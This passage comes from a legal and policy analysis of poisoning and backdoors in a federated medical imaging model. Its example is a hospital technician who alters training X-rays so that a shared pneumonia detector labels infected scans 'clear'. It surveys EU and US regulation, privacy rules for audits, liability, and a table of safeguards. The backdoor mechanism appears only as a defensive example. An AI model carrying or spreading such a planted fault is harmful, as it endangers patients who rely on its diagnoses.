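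The phrase "where appropriate" lets manufacturers argue that a particular measure is unnecessary. They might also argue that the duty does not cover dishonest participants, because it refers to "unauthorised third parties" and Hospital 4 has permission to train the shared model. No court has settled the point, but the argument looks weak because the sentence on poisoning does not repeat those words and nobody authorised the technician to alter X-rays.

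For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 also requires steps to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later training. Suppose the hospitals use the model's answers as draft labels. If the backdoor makes the model call a pneumonia X-ray "clear" and nobody corrects the label, the mislabeled X-ray enters the training data and reinforces the backdoor. The requirement would help here, but it does not address catastrophic forgetting or the risk that a remedy for forgetting also preserves a planted fault.

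The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's plans. Changes to a learning system do not require a new assessment if the manufacturer described them in advance and the notified body assessed them at the outset.

Other articles cover some of the safeguards around an update. Manufacturers must document where training data came from and design the system so that people can oversee it. Manufacturers and hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months could be too short, because Abtahi estimates that it would take 6 to 12 months to discover that a pneumonia detector had been poisoned.

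### How the AI Act combines with device law

The Medical Device Regulation already applies, and it requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to protect it against unauthorised access. The regulation does not mention poisoning, but a manufacturer that ignored a well-documented attack would struggle to claim that its software was state of the art.

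From August 2028, manufacturers will have to meet both sets of rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, confirms that they can use one risk and quality management system for both. It also repeats the rule that a product meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting those of Article 15. This rule will rarely help with diagnostic models, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation.

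Device law may also prevent the ten hospitals from avoiding these duties by building the model themselves. A European hospital can make a device for its own patients without the usual certification, but under the current regulation it may not transfer that device to another legal entity. Passing a model from one hospital to the next appears to be such a transfer, unless they all belong to the same legal entity. A consortium that uses its model in care will therefore usually need a certified manufacturer.

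### A delay to 2028, and perhaps another change

The amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They moved the start of the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, called the extra year too short because approval of bodies to assess AI might not begin until early 2027.

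A model that reaches the market before August 2028 is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. This rule is hard to apply to incremental learning because the manufacturer could argue that another month of training changes the weights but not the design. A regulator could reply that the weights determine what the model does. The amendments do not specify which reading is correct, so a consortium could train a model for years without knowing whether Article 15 applies to it.

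The amendments also instruct the European Commission to decide by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may limit Article 15, among others. The Medical Device Regulation does not mention poisoning, so the Commission would have difficulty showing that the regulation gives equal protection against it.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, which would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission would have to write similar requirements into device law. Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.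 On the same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. The reform is not yet law, so the August 2028 date stands for now.

### May one hospital inspect another's data?

Abtahi argues that privacy law hinders the detection of poisoning, but concedes that the obstacles are mostly practical. The American texts support the second claim much more than the first.

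HIPAA protects information that can identify a patient. If a hospital removes the identifiers listed in the rules, or an expert finds the risk of identification to be very small, HIPAA no longer restricts who may inspect the images. Searching training X-rays for a suspicious pattern does not require names. (Head scans need more care, because software can reconstruct a face from them.)

Some audits require patients' identities, such as a search for people who give the same scripted history at several hospitals. A hospital can generally share a record for another hospital's quality checks only if both have had a relationship with the patient. But several hospitals can hire the same contractor to combine their records and analyse them for health-care operations, which include quality assessment and fraud detection. The hospitals need contracts with the contractor but not each patient's consent.

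HIPAA requires some of the monitoring that would expose an attack. Hospitals must log activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, review those logs regularly and protect the information from improper alteration. They must also either adopt a way to confirm that nobody has altered it without permission or document why an alternative is reasonable. Signed image records would work well for this check. However, these duties cover only identifiable records. If the technician alters training copies after the hospital has removed identifying details, HIPAA does not require anyone to check them.

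The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. A hospital needs a legal basis for using health data and must also qualify for an exception to the general ban on using it. Abtahi points to the provisions on legitimate interests and on public health, but both have limits. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, which could rule out that provision for many public hospitals. The public-health exception covers the safety of medical devices but needs a basis in EU or national law. The best evidence for Abtahi's argument is that a consortium spanning several countries may have to justify the same audit differently in each one.

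Abtahi also writes that the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated pattern analysis that has legal or other significant effects. This overstates Article 22, which restricts decisions about a person made solely by automated means and has exceptions other than consent. Flagging an X-ray for a person to check is not such a decision. The GDPR also requires hospitals to protect the integrity of patient data and to test their security measures regularly, so searching for tampering can help them comply.

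Inspecting model updates is easier to justify than inspecting scans, but data protection law may still apply to them. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board advised that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Hospitals should therefore agree in advance who may examine each update, for what purpose, and how long they may keep it.

The amended AI Act also lets manufacturers use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. Such checks could expose a backdoor triggered by a demographic group, since its errors would look like bias. But one condition forbids giving other parties access to the data, so this permission does not let Hospital 5 examine Hospital 4's records.

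### The European Health Data Space

From March 2029, the European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, will also let researchers and others apply to national bodies for access to most kinds of health data. Permitted purposes include patient safety, the safety of medical devices, and the training and testing of algorithms, so an audit for poisoning could plausibly qualify. The auditors would work inside a secure computing environment and could take out only results that contain no personal data. Applying for a permit takes time, so this route suits a planned audit better than an emergency.

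Abtahi sees the scheme as both a risk and an opportunity. He describes it as linking 27 countries through federated learning and estimates that three to five compromised countries could poison a shared model. However, the regulation relies on permits and secure environments and does not require federated learning, so his estimate applies only to projects that choose it. The Commission must adopt detailed rules for the scheme by March 2027, and Abtahi recommends that they include robust aggregation and tests against attacks. He also suggests comparing models from different countries to find faults, as in the MEDLEY proposal.

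Privacy law arguably also helps prevent poisoning. Its limits on access reduce the number of people who can alter a scan, and the logs it requires help identify anyone who does.

### Who answers for Hospital 4's backdoor?

Suppose a company sells the shared model, and the model misses pneumonia in a patient at Hospital 7 because of Hospital 4's technician. The patient could try to hold the company, Hospital 4 or Hospital 7 responsible.

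In the EU, the company is the easiest party for the patient to sue. A new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the company was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. They must consider the model's ability to keep learning and the security requirements that apply to it when judging whether it was defective. The company cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the technician, though it can try to recover the money from Hospital 4.

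Products sold before the deadline remain under a 1985 directive, which was unclear about software. A model sold before then may still come under the new directive later because, according to the new directive's recitals, a product that changes substantially through an update or continuous learning counts as newly supplied from the date of the change.

Hospital 4's liability depends partly on what it contributed. If it trained the model and passed on new weights, the patient could argue that it made a defective component. That argument is harder to make if it supplied only images, because the directive does not treat information as a product. The patient could still sue Hospital 4 under national law for negligence, such as giving the technician unsupervised access. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made such claims easier when AI is involved.

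Hospital 7 would be liable for its own mistakes, such as using the model on patients it was not designed for or ignoring a warning. If its radiologists used the model properly and had no reason to doubt the answer, the patient would have a weak case against the hospital.

American patients would rely mainly on state law, which varies and has not settled whether software is a product. Federal law blocks many claims over devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices took a less demanding route, where more claims are possible. Hospital 4 would not automatically be liable for deliberate sabotage by an employee acting outside the job, but it could be liable for poor supervision.

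In both places, Hospital 4 pays only if someone can prove where the backdoor came from. Secure aggregation makes this difficult, so each hospital could keep a signed copy of every update it sends and agree to hand it over if there is an investigation. The contract should also state who pays for withdrawing the model, repeating the honest hospitals' training and finding the affected patients.

Under the amended AI Act, manufacturers will need written agreements with the suppliers of models, components and processes in a high-risk system. A hospital that retrains the model probably counts as a supplier, but one that sends only images may not, because the requirement does not mention data. The requirement also exempts most free and open-source components, which could include many pretrained weights.

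### Which safeguards are binding?

The table shows how the rules apply to a model that clinicians use on patients. "No rule" means no device, AI or health-data rule discussed here specifically requires or recommends the safeguard, although a general duty of care may still support it. The entry on vetting also draws on NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which covers larger hospitals.

| Safeguard | United States | European Union |
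|---|---|---|
| Measures aimed at poisoning | Recommended, in draft guidance | Binding from August 2028, where appropriate |
| Vetting of members | Binding for each hospital's control of its own staff's access; no rule for consortia | Binding for larger hospitals, as a general duty to manage suppliers' security risks |
| Signed records of images and labels | Binding duty to protect identifiable records from alteration; no rule on signatures | Binding from August 2028 to document the data's origin; no rule on signatures |
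| Control of code and pretrained weights | Binding list of software components for connected devices | Binding from August 2028, with an exemption from supplier agreements for most open-source components |
| Limits on one hospital's influence | No rule | No rule |
| Quarantine and outside tests | Binding duty to validate changes; no rule that other hospitals do it | Binding duty to validate changes; no rule that other hospitals do it |
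| Approval by two parties | No rule | No rule |
| Monitoring by site | Binding duty to report serious harm; wider monitoring recommended | Binding duty to monitor devices in use; no rule on separate results for each site |
| Comparison with older models | No rule | No rule |
| Logs of the model's operation | No rule | Binding from August 2028, for at least six months |
| Review by clinicians | No rule | Binding from August 2028, as human oversight |
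| Saved versions and rollback | The FDA can order a recall; no rule on keeping old weights | Binding duty to correct or withdraw unsafe devices; no rule on keeping old weights |
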